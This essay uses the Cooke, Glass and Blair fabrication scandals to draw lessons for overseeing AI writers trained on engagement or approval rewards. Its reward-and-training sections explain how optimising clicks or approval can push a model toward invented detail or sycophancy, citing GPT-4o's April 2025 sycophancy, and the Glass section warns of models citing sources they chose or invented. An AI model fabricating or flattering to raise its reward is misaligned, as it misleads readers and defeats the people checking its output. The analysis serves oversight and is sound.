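# Lessons from newsroom verification for overseeing AI writers rewarded for engagement or approval

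## How newsrooms check reporting, and what it means to reward an AI writer for engagement

Newsroom verification means checking a reporter's claims against evidence that does not come from the reporter alone. News organisations divide this work among several people, most of whom are looking for mistakes. Occasionally a reporter has got past all of them by fabrication, which means presenting invented people, quotes, scenes or events as reported fact. Some of the publications then investigated how it had happened and printed the results. Those investigations are relevant to AI writers, meaning language models, alone or inside larger systems, that produce text people read as information. Companies train some of these models on how audiences respond to their text, and an audience can respond as strongly to an invention as to a fact.

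### The Janet Cooke case

On September 28, 1980, The Washington Post printed "Jimmy's World" on its front page. In the article, 26-year-old reporter Janet Cooke described an eight-year-old heroin addict living in the city with his mother and her boyfriend, a dealer, all of whom she had invented. The main record of the affair is by the paper's ombudsman, who handled complaints independently of the editors involved (Green, 1981, *THE PLAYERS*). Green questioned the Post's editors and reporters, though Cooke refused an interview, and published the findings four days after her confession.

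Cooke had begun with real research on heroin in Washington, during which she mentioned an eight-year-old addict to Milton Coleman, the city editor. Coleman sent her to find him. After two weeks she came back without the boy, and a week later she said she had found a different one. Coleman told her she could promise the mother anonymity, and did not ask for the mother's name or street address. The managing editor, Howard Simons, said half jokingly that he did not want to know the child's identity. Coleman saw a first name in Cooke's draft, and she told him which school the boy attended. As a result, people in the newsroom came to believe that Coleman knew who the child was.

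Readers wanted the boy rescued. The police searched the city for 17 days and found nobody. At one point the mayor announced that officials knew the boy and that he was receiving treatment. This was untrue, but it reassured the Post's top editors. About three weeks after publication, Simons told Coleman to go with Cooke and find the child. A day after hearing of the plan, Cooke said the family had moved to Baltimore.

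The Post entered the article for a Pulitzer Prize, and it won on April 13, 1981. The Toledo Blade, where Cooke had worked before, was preparing an item about her when it noticed that the Associated Press's biography of her didn't match its own information. Cooke had written that biography herself on a Post form, and nobody at the paper had checked it. It listed a degree from Vassar College, a master's from the University of Toledo and a period at the Sorbonne. The Associated Press called the Post the next day. Coleman telephoned Vassar's registrar, whose records showed only one year of classes, and after a long night of questioning Cooke admitted that there was no Jimmy. She had been able to defend the story for six and a half months because nobody could look the boy up the way Coleman looked up her degree.

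### What each layer of checking sees

Like most newspapers, the Post left accuracy mainly to the reporter. Borel, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) call this the newspaper model in *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*. Under this model, editors look for weak claims and gaps in the sourcing but do not check a text line by line.

The assigning editor is the best placed of them, since he or she sees the drafts and can ask how the reporter knows. But the editor takes it on trust that the reporter was there. Coleman did some checking. He asked someone knowledgeable whether blood enters the syringe the way Cooke described, and it does. But this only established that Cooke knew how people inject heroin, which any of the drug counsellors she had interviewed could have told her. Coleman also half-expected the editors above him to catch whatever he missed, and he later thought they had taken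 it for granted that he knew.

Copy editors read the article after the editors do. They correct style and grammar, and at some papers they also compare names, dates and figures with written sources. They do not usually telephone the people in a story, so they assume that those people exist. If an article gives no surnames and no address for its main characters, copy editors have very little to look up.

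Many magazines add a fact-checker, a person other than the writer who checks the text before publication. The job goes back to the research department that Time set up in 1923, according to *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), an essay in the Columbia Journalism Review. The checker compares every statement with the reporter's notes, recordings and documents, and sometimes calls the sources again. Borel and colleagues report that the magazine Discover allowed up to 25 hours to check a feature of 3,100 words. At that pace, "Jimmy's World" would have taken about 18 hours. Only 34 percent of the science outlets in their survey gave the task to designated checkers.

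The weak point is that checkers rely on material from the reporter. In the usual routine, as described by GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, the reporter hands over the sources and notes with the draft. A reporter who forges the notes can therefore mislead the checker, and a large checking department did not stop Claas Relotius from inventing stories at the German magazine Der Spiegel. Cooke had not forged her notes. Her file held 145 pages of them and two hours of tape, but no interview with the boy. A checker who asked for the file would probably have caught her, unless she had used the promise of anonymity to withhold it. No editor opened the file until the night she confessed.

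Lawyers read for a different danger, that someone will sue or a court will demand a source's name. At its counsel's suggestion, the Post changed the boyfriend's origin in Cooke's story from Atlanta to the South and cut the words "public housing", because either detail might let somebody trace the family. This would have been sensible protection for a real source, but Cooke had invented the family, and the changes removed two of the few details an outsider could have tested. Bob Woodward, who ran the metropolitan staff, separated stories that might involve libel or criminal charges from all the others. He put this one among the others because it identified nobody it could defame.

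They also don't ask for corrections. Corrections come after publication and depend on a reader who knows better and takes the trouble to complain, so even ordinary mistakes often go uncorrected. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers in which 97 percent of errors were never corrected. An ombudsman with access to the staff and the files can do more, but relies on people to come forward with what they know. Green had been ombudsman since September 1980, but began this inquiry only after Cooke had confessed and the executive editor, Ben Bradlee, invited it.

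The remaining check is rival reporters, who have no obligation to the writer and may hold records that the writer's employer lacks. But they normally see only the published text, and the Blade became involved by chance, because Cooke had worked there and won a prize.

After the case, newspapers began requiring reporters to tell an editor who their unnamed sources were, according to CJR's *The fabulist who changed journalism* (2016), a retrospective by a former colleague of Cooke's. Green had recommended the same thing. The rule helps only if the editor uses the name to check the story. When Bradlee finally asked, Cooke gave full names for the boy, his mother and the boyfriend, as well as a street. Coleman became certain the story was false when he drove her to that street and she could not point to a house.

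### Error and fabrication

When checkers look for errors, they assume the writer is honest. An honest writer has gathered facts and kept some record of them, so a mistake usually shows up as a mismatch between the text and the record, and the writer will be glad to have it fixed. A writer who fabricates may have no record, or may have invented one that matches the text. The checker then needs evidence that the writer doesn't control.

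Signs of quality that work well for honest reporting can mislead when the writer invents things. Cooke's first draft ran to 13 and a half pages and included an eight-foot plaid sofa, a rubber plant and the brand of the stereo. Coleman found the description convincing. Such detail is decent evidence in an honest reporter's draft, because the reporter has to go and look to get it, but a writer who invents can produce it with no effort.

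Bradlee thought no newsroom could have stopped her. He told Green that there is "no system to protect you from a pathological liar" and that anyone who built one would never make a deadline. Green concluded that the system had failed because nobody used it. On this article, Green's argument is more convincing. The second draft was ready nine days before publication, and the steps that discredited the story (calling a registrar, reading the notes, driving across town) took less than a day. Bradlee's point is stronger when applied to the whole paper, because editors there made perhaps 150 decisions on stories each day and could not have sent someone across town for every one.

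AI writers blur the distinction between error and fabrication somewhat. A language model can hallucinate, stating something false as if it were fact, without any intention to deceive. But to a checker, a hallucination resembles fabrication more than error, because there may be no interview or document behind it. Asking the model to confirm the statement only produces more text from the same writer.

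### Reward, proxies and training

Ordinary reporters can start fabricating details when editors scold them for leaving those details out. In 1913 the New York World set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, and its first director, Isaac White, noticed that half a dozen of the paper's shipwreck stories each included the rescue of a cat. *What do ombudsmen do?*, by Tate, relays the maritime reporter's explanation to White. One wrecked ship had carried a cat, and the reporter built his story around it. Editors at other papers scolded their reporters for missing it. The next wreck had no cat, but the rival reporters added one to be safe. The World's reporter was scolded for leaving it out, and after that all the reporters always included a cat.

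The editors presumably wanted close observation of shipwrecks, but they rewarded a proxy, something measured in place of what is wanted. No single article would have revealed the practice, and White found it by reading several together.

A language model's reward is a number that training adjusts the model to increase, unlike the pay, praise or promotion a reporter might receive. The model first becomes fluent by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model's internal settings to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers repeat this many times, and the truth of a response affects the process only to the extent that it affects the score.

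People cannot score every draft, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores people would give. It usually learns from preference votes, in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each response *y* a score *r*(*y*) such that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and the wider the gap, the more likely the rater is to pick the higher-scoring one.

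Clicks can take the place of the votes. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta did this for a tool that rewrites advertisers' copy. They collected past ads that differed only in their wording, with the same image, title and target audience, and labelled whichever version had the higher click rate as the preferred one. A reward model learned from these pairs. The writing model, AdLlama, then trained to maximise

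*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL − α · length(*y*)

where *x* is the advertiser's original text and *y* the new version. KL measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click rate 6.7 percent higher than those whose tool had merely learned to imitate curated ads.

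Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy. Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a steady signal, so Meta trained on clicks. It added the length term because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. That term addresses one gap between the score and the goal, and it was easy to add because a computer can count words. A term for whether a statement is true would be much harder to write.

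The reward can also be further removed from real readers. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from a short-video platform to predict how a given user would react to an item, then used its predicted star ratings as the reward for a second model. That reward is a guess at a rating, which is a stand-in for what the user values. The second model recommends items rather than writing them, but the same arrangement could score text.

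Optimising a proxy can cause trouble even if the proxy and the goal usually go together. Suppose that a text's score is the sum of how well it informs and whatever else attracts clicks. Choosing the better of two drafts will tend to improve both parts, but choosing the best of a million favours drafts in which the second part is exceptionally large. If the two parts vary independently, the winner should still inform better than an average draft, though by less than its score suggests. The result is worse where the two parts compete. A true story can be only as dramatic as the events were, and finding a dramatic one takes longer than inventing one, so past some point the easiest way to raise the score is to give up accuracy. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the model close to where it started, but it does not change which direction raises the score.

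The human response behind a reward may be engagement or approval. Engagement is what an audience does with a text, such as clicking, reading, sharing or coming back. Approval is a judgement that the text is good, whether it comes from a reader, a paid rater, an editor or a prize jury. Some signals, such as a "like", are a bit of both, but a text can also get engagement without approval, or approval without engagement. "Jimmy's World" drew heavy engagement, with days of telephone calls to the Post, many from people who called the article racist or criminal. Approval came mostly from people inside the profession, who knew no more about the boy than the callers did. The publisher sent a warm note, the Post moved the writer to its daily metropolitan staff on the Monday after publication, and the article won the Pulitzer.

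Rewarding clicks encourages a model to write whatever provokes or intrigues readers, while rewarding approval encourages it to write whatever suits the judge. A model trained on approval can become sycophantic, telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in April 2025.

### Four questions

The same four questions apply to each case, whether the writer is a person or a model:

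1. Did the fabrication leave a trace that somebody could check?
2. Who had access to the facts independently of the writer?
3. Where did doubts go?
4. What did editors, audiences or trainers reward?

In Cooke's case, the notes and the missing house answer the first question. The promise of anonymity largely settles the second, because it meant the police had to search without a name or an address.

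Many people at the Post doubted the story. Courtland Milloy, a reporter, was looking for a second child addict with Cooke when he drove her through the neighbourhood where Jimmy supposedly lived, and she could not say whether they had passed the house. Milloy told Coleman, who suspected he was jealous. Vivian Aplin-Brownlee, Cooke's first editor at the paper, told Coleman that she had never believed the story. Cooke's roommate, also a Post reporter, had looked through the notes, found nothing about the boy and told no editor. Before the Pulitzer entry went in, a couple of dozen staff members discussed their suspicions but kept them from the top editors because they felt they could prove nothing. The proof was in the notes, which only the editors could demand, and Bradlee said that nobody had ever brought him a doubt. Green observed that the editors seemed to trust what their reporters wrote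 but not what they thought.

While working on the article, Cooke told a friend that it was her ticket off the weekly section. She had good reason to think so, because before she claimed to have met an eight-year-old addict, Coleman had told her that such a child was a front-page story.

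## Stephen Glass at The New Republic: when the writer supplies the evidence

Janet Cooke had no notes on the boy she invented, so any editor who opened her file could have caught her, but Stephen Glass forged notes for his stories. Between June 1996 and May 1998, he got dozens of partly or wholly invented articles past the fact-checkers at The New Republic, a Washington political weekly. The most detailed official record is *In re Glass* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of California refused him a licence to practise law. It draws on sworn testimony from Glass, two of his editors and one of his checkers.

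Glass's fabrications started small. In a 2003 CBS News interview, *Stephen Glass*, he recalled that one article needed only the right quotation to be perfect, so he made one up and left it in. By 1998 he was inventing whole articles.

### Notes as proof

The New Republic had no fact-checkers in 1994, and added them after one of its young writers, Ruth Shalit, admitted to plagiarism. Rosin, a former colleague and close friend of Glass, recalls in *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I'm Sorry* (2014) that he had headed the new fact-checking department.

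A checker can look up a vote in Congress or the spelling of a senator's name. But if Glass described a conversation among students in a hotel room, the only other record was his notes, so the checker compared the article with those. Poynter, a journalism institute that interviewed the people involved 25 years later, reports that colleagues at The New Republic assumed a writer who had notes had done the reporting. Comparing an article with its notes catches an honest reporter's mistakes, but Glass made up both, so a match was no evidence that the conversation had taken place.

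Glass forged his notes carefully, down to diagrams of meetings that never took place. Joseph Landau, one of the checkers, testified that Glass had a better reputation for accuracy than other writers because his notes were so thorough. Glass also tended to leave the checking until the last minute, when there was no time to go through an article face to face. If he could not support a fact, he promised to telephone the source, and soon came back with a confirmation and some updated material. Landau took this as a sign that the checking was working, but he was relying on Glass's word instead of calling the sources himself.

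Glass also mixed his inventions with facts. He told CBS News that he would open with something true, follow it with something partly true, and work up to "a complete whopper", by which time people believed him. A checker who confirmed the opening would have had good reason to check the rest less carefully.

### What the office rewarded

Colleagues liked the invented parts best. Glass testified that "what everyone remembers about my pieces are the fake things", and that they gave him status in staff meetings. Leon Wieseltier, the literary editor, recalled everyone waiting for Glass's turn to speak.

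Rosin describes helping with an article about a Monica Lewinsky memorabilia convention that did not exist. The draft was dull except for a line about a sex doll, and Rosin asked whether there were more details like that. Glass came up with several, including a condom named after Lewinsky. He later told Rosin that "the normal editing process wound up directing the fabrications". The editors who wanted a cat in every shipwreck had a similar effect on their reporters, but Glass got his feedback while he was still writing.

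Martin Peretz, who owned the magazine, testified that he blamed himself, and the editors even more, for encouraging zany, shocking articles and failing to see how improbable some of them were. Peretz was a friendly witness for Glass, so readers might discount his testimony a little. Rosin's story is harder to discount because it embarrasses her.

### Complaints before 1998

Objections to an article usually come from the people in it, but many of the people in Glass's articles did not exist. He told CBS News that "those people don't write letters". The complaints that did arrive came from real people and organisations he had placed among the invented ones.

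In "Spring Breakdown" (March 1997), Glass described young conservatives drinking, taking drugs and humiliating a woman during a political conference at a Washington hotel. He mentioned an open minibar and little bottles scattered on the carpet. The chairman of the American Conservative Union replied in a letter to the editor that none of the hotel's rooms had a minibar. One call to the hotel could have settled the question, but the magazine did not retract the article until after Glass had left.

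A representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed another article, which portrayed Baldwin and his brother as ignorant celebrities on a campaign bus tour and described Baldwin giving out autographs. Glass rejected the complaint in print, and the matter seemed settled in his favour. About a decade later, he admitted in his application to the California bar that he had invented the autograph seekers and a person who belittled Baldwin's grasp of campaign finance. A budget-cutting coalition also complained that Glass had made up members of the group (Robertson, 1998, *Shattered Glass at The New Republic*).

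When one of Glass's sources challenged the facts of an article, Michael Kelly, the editor until 1997, wrote back accusing the source of lying and demanding an apology. Rosin explains this as loyalty to a young staff. Editors have some reason to side with their writers, since people also complain about accurate articles that make them look bad, but Kelly took the word of the one person whose honesty was in dispute.

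Charles Lane, who succeeded Kelly, later thought that confirmation bias had helped Glass, because the staff were inclined to believe that young Republicans were monsters. The small office also made Glass harder to catch. Asking a writer to fix a date is fairly easy, but Jason Zengerle, who checked "Hack Heaven", told Poynter that "to catch Steve, you would have had to accuse him of fraud", and that this was hard to do among 10 or 15 colleagues.

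### The check at Forbes Digital Tool

"Hack Heaven" appeared in the issue dated May 18, 1998. The article said that a 15-year-old named Ian Restil had broken into the computers of a software company called Jukt Micronics, demanded money, a sports car and pornographic magazines, and got a job offer. Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the website of Forbes magazine. An editor there gave him the article to follow up, and at first he assumed that it was true and that he had missed the story.

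Penenberg first emailed hackers he trusted, and none of them had heard of the events. He then looked up the company on several search engines and found no website, which was odd for a large software firm. Next, he and his colleagues went through the article claim by claim and asked who would know about each one if it were true. Penenberg (1998) lists the answers in *lies, damned lies, and fiction*.

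| What Glass described | Whom Forbes asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jukt Micronics, a big California software firm | The software publishers' trade association, the state tax board, the secretary of state's office, telephone listings in all 15 area codes | No tax payments, registration or listing |
| Radio announcements in Nevada telling companies not to deal with hackers | The attorney general's office, Las Vegas police, the highway patrol, four large radio stations, two newspapers | Nobody knew of them |
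| A joint police project in 18 states, the Center for Interstate Online Investigations | The Justice Department, the FBI, the Customs Department, police in California and New Hampshire | Nobody had heard of it |
| A conference in Bethesda, Maryland, run by the National Assembly of Hackers | Hackers | Nobody knew the group or had attended |
| A Uniform Computer Security Act under consideration in 21 states | Law enforcement officials and the national body for uniform state laws | Nobody knew of it |

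A search of Lexis-Nexis, a large database of news and legal documents, found only one mention of Jukt Micronics, in Glass's own article. The company's only telephone number was for a cell phone.

Penenberg remarked that it is hard to prove something does not exist. A failed search means little if the thing could easily exist without leaving a record, as a teenage hacker could. But a company in California has to register and pay taxes, and a radio campaign has to air on a station. Forbes looked for the records a real company or campaign would have left, and each failed search made an innocent explanation less likely.

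Penenberg read the article on a Tuesday, and Forbes published its findings that Sunday. Lane did not know of any questions about the article until Forbes approached him (Penenberg, 1998, *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers*).

### Lane's own investigation

Lane told Glass to hand over the telephone numbers and addresses of everyone in the article. Glass produced a full list, along with other material that seemed to support it:

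- **Notes** from interviews that had never taken place.
- **Business cards** for invented people.
- **Voicemail accounts**, some with voices that sounded altered to Lane. He called the numbers and kept reaching recordings.
- **Email accounts**, including one for the teenage hacker. Lane wrote to it and got strange replies.
- **A newsletter**, *Computer Insider*, supposedly the official publication of the National Assembly of Hackers, with a mention of the coming conference.
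- **A website** for Jukt Micronics, with a letter complaining about The New Republic's coverage. It was on the members' pages of America Online, where ordinary subscribers put their personal sites, and Lane saw at once that no Silicon Valley company would use them.

The Supreme Court of California found that Glass made the notes, cards, voicemail, website and newsletters at home in one night, after Lane challenged him. Glass has said that he also used such props to get articles into print. For "Hack Heaven", at least the website must have been made after publication, because it contained a reply to the published article. Zengerle, who checked the article before publication, regrets taking Glass's word for things. So it seems Glass needed little more than his word and his notes to get the article published, and made most of the other evidence after somebody outside the office started asking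 questions.

Lane then asked to see where the hackers had met. Glass took him to Bethesda and picked out a building that he had never entered. Lane looked at the lobby and said nobody could hold a conference there. Glass improvised, saying there had been tables around the perimeter. A person who worked in the building told them no such event had taken place. Cooke's story had ended in much the same way, when she could not point out the house on the street.

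Back at the office, Glass told the executive editor and others that Lane was treating him unfairly. They spoke up for him, and Lane suspended him instead of firing him. The next day, Lane confronted Glass with evidence that Glass's brother had posed as a source. The cell phone number listed for Jukt Micronics was the brother's. Glass confessed, and Lane fired him.

### Why an outsider could do it in days

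Staff at The New Republic could have made the same calls. The tax board would have answered their checkers as readily as it answered Forbes, and the first search took no special skill. Penenberg told Robertson that editors at Forbes Digital Tool would have noticed the vague description of the company and asked which city it was in and whether it was publicly traded.

The difference was partly that Penenberg knew the subject. He covered hackers for a living, and later compared the experience to being a baseball reporter who learns about a brand new team from another publication. He also needed facts of his own for a follow-up, while a checker at The New Republic only had to be satisfied with the facts Glass supplied. And because he was a rival who did not know Glass, he could call a tax office about the article as ordinary reporting, when the same call from a colleague might have looked like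 an accusation.

Luck also played a part. Glass had written about a subject Penenberg knew well, and had filled the article with companies, laws and agencies that would have left public records if they were real. David Churbuck, the site's founding editor, called the discovery accidental. The checking also took several reporters and Forbes's librarians most of a week, and no weekly could do that for every article. But a magazine could do the first half hour of it, which would have been enough here to raise the alarm.

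### How many articles he fabricated

Published counts of Glass's fabricated articles differ mainly because he confessed slowly. The New Republic first admitted to three invented articles and part of a fourth. In June 1998 it added 23 more, making 27, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles*. The New Republic said he had written 41 articles in all, according to Commonweal, a Catholic magazine that reprinted parts of the apology, while the court counted 42. The figure "at least 27 of 41" uses The New Republic's counts.

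Lane had flagged four other articles, but Glass denied that they contained fabrications. When he applied to the California bar, he admitted to those four and to another four that Lane had never suspected. That brings the total to 35, assuming that the 27 the magazine established in 1998 excluded the four he had denied. This seems likely, because his lawyer said that year that Glass confirmed the magazine's findings. Poynter gives "at least 36" without a breakdown. Glass testified that "all but a handful" of the 42 contained fabrications, which fits 36 much better than 27, so the true number is probably 36 or slightly more.

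Some accounts also use the number 42 for a different count. Poynter (2014) reports that Glass's lawyers acknowledged 42 fabricated articles, including work for other publications. *The Trial of Stephen Glass* (Shafer, 2011) names Policy Review, Harper's, George and Rolling Stone.

Lane never suspected four of the fabricated articles, even though the staff spent weeks after the confession re-reporting everything Glass had written. They underlined phrases in blue if they were true, in red if they were false and in pencil if nobody could tell. The magazine also hired a private investigator. This was far more scrutiny than any article gets before publication, by people who already knew that the writer was a liar, and it still missed roughly one in nine of the fabricated articles.

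### Would stricter checking have stopped him?

Mother Jones, an investigative magazine, had assigned Glass an article for its July 1998 issue, but he never submitted it. Its staff instead reviewed his work for The New Republic. In *Half Full of It*, which presents the results, Cox writes that their first reaction was "It never would have happened here."

They tried to verify two organisations. One was the Union of Concerned Santas and Easter Bunnies, which Glass said a former mall Santa named Richard Claus had founded in South Carolina. They found no trace of it in news databases or a standard directory of associations, and no telephone listing for Claus. A spokeswoman for a Santa training school said the union was plausible only "if you're a nut". The other, Successories Hurt Employees, supposedly opposed a company's motivational posters, but the company's chief executive had never heard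 of the group.

The New Republic's staff could have made these ordinary checks before publication. But the exercise does not show that Mother Jones would have caught Glass, because its staff already knew that he invented things and they chose two names that were easy to search for. Cox acknowledges the benefit of hindsight.

Harper's is a better test, because it took pride in its fact-checkers and did publish Glass. In February 1998 it ran "Prophets and Losses", about his supposed time as a telephone psychic. Glass later admitted to forging notes for it. Harper's retracted the article almost 18 years later, calculating that at least 5,647 of its 7,902 words were based on fabrications (iMediaEthics, *Harper's Issues its First Retraction*). Much of the article consisted of conversations with anonymous callers whom a checker could not have looked up, but a checker could have telephoned the managers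 whose remarks Glass made up.

Lane argued at the time that fact-checking is no defence against systematic deception. That is true of checking against the writer's notes, however many hours a magazine spends on it, but checkers would have stopped "Hack Heaven" if they had contacted people Glass did not control, such as officials at a tax board. Even this might not have exposed a single invented remark attributed to an unnamed person in an otherwise accurate article. To keep out such a remark, an editor would have had to insist on a source that somebody else could reach, or cut it.

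Glass's notes, cards, voicemails and website looked like several pieces of evidence, but they all came from him, so together they were no stronger evidence than his word. The same goes for the telephone calls he offered to make on Landau's behalf. Lane told CBS News that if Glass said it was sunny, he would check with two other people. Even a genuine source is weaker evidence if the writer picked it, because the writer can leave out anyone who would disagree. A language model that supports its claims with sources it chose or invented leaves its reader in the same position as Glass's checkers.

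## Jayson Blair at The New York Times: warnings and complaints that did not connect

Jayson Blair, a reporter at The New York Times, wrote about real people in some of the most heavily covered news of 2002 and 2003. Unlike the people Stephen Glass invented, many of them could have told the paper that Blair had never visited them, but most kept quiet. Editors at the Times had also worried about his work for years, but the warnings did not reach the editors who needed them. Blair resigned on May 1, 2003, aged 27, after another newspaper noticed that he had copied one of its articles.

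### The complaint from San Antonio

On April 18, 2003, the San Antonio Express-News published an article by Macarena Hernandez about Juanita Anguiano, a Texas woman whose son was missing in Iraq. Eight days later, the Times ran Blair's article about the same woman on its front page. It carried the dateline Los Fresnos, Texas, indicating that Blair had reported from there. Hernandez, who had been an intern at the Times with Blair, recognised whole passages of her own work.

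According to Rosen's *All About The Retrospect* (2003), Blair's mention of Martha Stewart furniture on Anguiano's patio bothered Hernandez more than the copying. When she had visited, the furniture was indoors and still in its boxes. She went back to look, found none on the patio, and began to wonder whether Blair had been there at all.

Hernandez called the recruiter who had hired both her and Blair at the Times. Mnookin (2004), who interviewed the journalists involved, reports that the national editor, Jim Roberts, called Blair the same day, and Blair said he had mixed up his notes. Mnookin also reports that Blair told Hernandez their quotations might match because Anguiano's daughter had translated for him. Hernandez knew this was false because Anguiano speaks English.

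The next day Blair came to the office with notebooks of what he said were his notes from Los Fresnos. Notes had been enough for Glass's checkers, but the Times wanted expense reports that would prove Blair had travelled to Texas. He resigned instead of producing them. That afternoon a Times media reporter, Jacques Steinberg, telephoned Anguiano as she was leaving for her son's funeral. He asked several times whether she might have forgotten a visit from Blair, and she was sure Blair had never come. She had not known about the article until Steinberg called.

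### Where Blair had been

The Times assigned five reporters and three editors to review Blair's work. They began with half a dozen suspect articles and had more than 30 after an all-night session. Their findings, published on May 11, identified problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written since he began working for the national desk in October 2002. That figure includes plagiarism as well as fabrication. Spot checks of his earlier work found more possible fabrications.

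Blair had spent months pretending to travel around the country while he stayed in New York. The investigators worked this out from several kinds of evidence:

- **Expenses.** They spent hours on questions such as whether he could have had breakfast at a certain restaurant in Brooklyn and still reached Washington by the afternoon.
- **E-mail.** They saw signs that he had been sending the national editor progress reports from another floor of the same building.
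- **Photographs.** He had taken details from pictures to suggest that he had seen a place or met a person, according to the Times's findings as quoted by PBS.
- **The people in the articles.** Two of the reporters telephoned them and asked whether they remembered talking to Blair.

The Times already had Blair's expense accounts before Hernandez complained. An article in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports describes the contradictions in them as a significant clue that the paper missed, and notes that organisations often overlook such details among masses of irrelevant information. But comparing a reporter's receipts with the datelines on his articles is not difficult, and it does not require an editor to judge whether a scene sounds authentic, a judgment that Cooke's and Glass's editors got wrong. The check catches only reporters who lie about where they were, so it would miss one who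 makes the trip and then invents the conversations.

### Warnings that stayed in one department

People had doubted Blair since college. At the University of Maryland's student newspaper, he had more corrections than the paper allowed its reporters. He once blamed a missed deadline on a gas leak that he said had nearly killed him in his campus apartment, but a colleague learned from the housing department that the campus had no gas connections. Former students told Rosen they had tried to warn the journalism school. The associate dean remembered complaints about Blair's personality and management style, but none about his ethics.

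Blair's energy impressed other people. He arrived early, stayed late and wanted to file two or three stories a day. The Boston Globe, where he had been an intern, described him as a hard worker with "sharp elbows", and the Times then offered him an internship. Blair told the Times that people at the Globe would say they didn't like him. Howell Raines, later the executive editor, said this candour impressed the interviewers.

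In January 2001 the Times made Blair a staff reporter over the objections of the metropolitan editor, Jonathan Landman, according to EBSCO's *New York Times Reporter Jayson Blair Is Exposed as a Fraud*. After September 11 his error rate rose sharply. His editors made allowances because he said he had lost a cousin in the attack on the Pentagon, but he had invented the cousin. In April 2002 Landman wrote to newsroom administrators: "We have to stop Jayson from writing for the Times. Right now." The paper warned Blair that he could lose his job, and he took leave. Raines later said that neither he nor the managing editor, Gerald Boyd, had seen the message, although according to EBSCO, Landman sent it to Boyd.

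Six months later the national desk borrowed Blair because it needed more reporters to cover a series of sniper attacks around Washington. *The Jayson Blair Affair* (Rieder, 2003) points out that nobody told the national editor or the Washington bureau about his record. So when people challenged two of his sniper scoops, the editors had no particular reason to distrust him. They did not ask who his anonymous sources were, though newspapers had adopted this precaution after the Cooke case. One of his sniper articles had five anonymous sources.

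Blair's corrections were also scattered across departments. In iMediaEthics' *New York Times senior editor Greg Brock talks about new NY Times correction database*, Brock, who later oversaw corrections at the Times, said Blair had about 50, "but no one person knew". Some departments kept their own records of errors and others kept none. Blair would make a few mistakes in one department and then move to another. Anyone could have found the corrections by searching the paper's archive, but Brock doubted anybody had thought to check.

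Blair's 50 corrections in more than 600 articles come to about one for every 12. Raines told the investigators that this was a poor measure of a reporter, since some were only for misspellings or caption mistakes. He had a point, because even an honest reporter can get many corrections. The count can also miss fabrication. Blair's 80 or so articles for the Globe had led to just one correction and one clarification, yet the Globe later found that he had apparently faked an interview with Washington's mayor. But an editor who had seen the corrections, Landman's message and the complaints about the sniper coverage together would have had good reason to check where Blair was.

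Mnookin reports that some editors also kept quiet because they were afraid of Raines's temper. He argues that Raines and Boyd sometimes ignored warnings because they disliked the editors who gave them. The same problem affected the investigation, whose reporters asked for a guarantee that neither man would read their article before publication. They cited the ombudsman's report on Cooke at The Washington Post as a precedent, but Allan Siegal, the assistant managing editor in charge, answered that the Times had no ombudsman. Raines refused to e-mail the staff asking them to cooperate, but he finally agreed not to read the article unless there was a last-minute need.

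### What the Siegal Committee blamed

Raines and Boyd left the paper in June 2003. The following month, a committee of 25 Times employees and three outside journalists, chaired by Siegal, published a report on the affair. The committee mainly blamed poor communication among editors who had failed to act on the warning signs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff*. It also said that Blair had risen partly because of "a climate of isolation, intimidation, favoritism and unrelenting pressure". In their own chapter, the outside members criticised a pattern of "tough supervision and lenient forgiveness", as quoted in PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Creates New Public Editor Position* (2003). Editors had reprimanded Blair severely, then kept and promoted him.

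Poor communication explains the critical failure better than intimidation does. Intimidation did not stop Landman from writing his message, and the administrators acted on it by warning Blair. But when Blair moved to the national desk, nobody told his new editors about the warning. A less intimidating executive editor might have heard about Blair sooner, but somebody would still have had to pass his record on to the national desk.

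Blair is black, and City Journal, a conservative magazine, argued that the Times had let its pursuit of racial diversity override its professional standards. The Siegal Committee rejected this explanation. Bill Keller, the new executive editor, said that the diversity programme applied the same standards to everyone and that the paper had failed to meet them in Blair's case.

Journal-isms, a column on diversity in the news media, quotes conflicting testimony that the committee had heard about the 2001 promotion. Landman said, "I think race was the decisive factor in his promotion", and admitted that he had objected less firmly because of it. Boyd, who led the recruiting committee and, like Blair, was black, said that the paper was promoting reporters with less experience at the time and that Blair would certainly have been promoted at some point.

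Landman's testimony is hard to dismiss because he supervised Blair and was describing his own conduct as well as Boyd's. It makes any denial that race played a part unconvincing. But the promotion came almost two years before the sniper attacks and does not explain why the national desk did not know about the warnings or why nobody asked for the names of Blair's sources. Glass, who was white, also got away with fabrication for years because his editors liked him and defended him against complaints.

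The committee hoped that no rogue journalist would ever again exploit the paper's "failure to share warning signs". An article in Nieman Reports doubted that the committee's approach would work. Its author counted well over 100 recommendations from this committee and other internal groups, and warned that adding so many safeguards at once would complicate the newsroom and create new ways for things to go wrong. The article gave no example of a recommendation that had done harm. Still, the most important failure in Blair's case had a simple remedy, which was for an editor lending a reporter to another desk to tell that desk what was in the reporter's file.

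### Why people in the articles kept quiet

Susan Tifft, a journalism professor who co-wrote a book about the family that owns the Times, said on PBS's *Policing Papers* that people Blair had quoted without interviewing never contacted the paper, partly because they did not know where to go. Anguiano could not have complained, because she hadn't seen the article.

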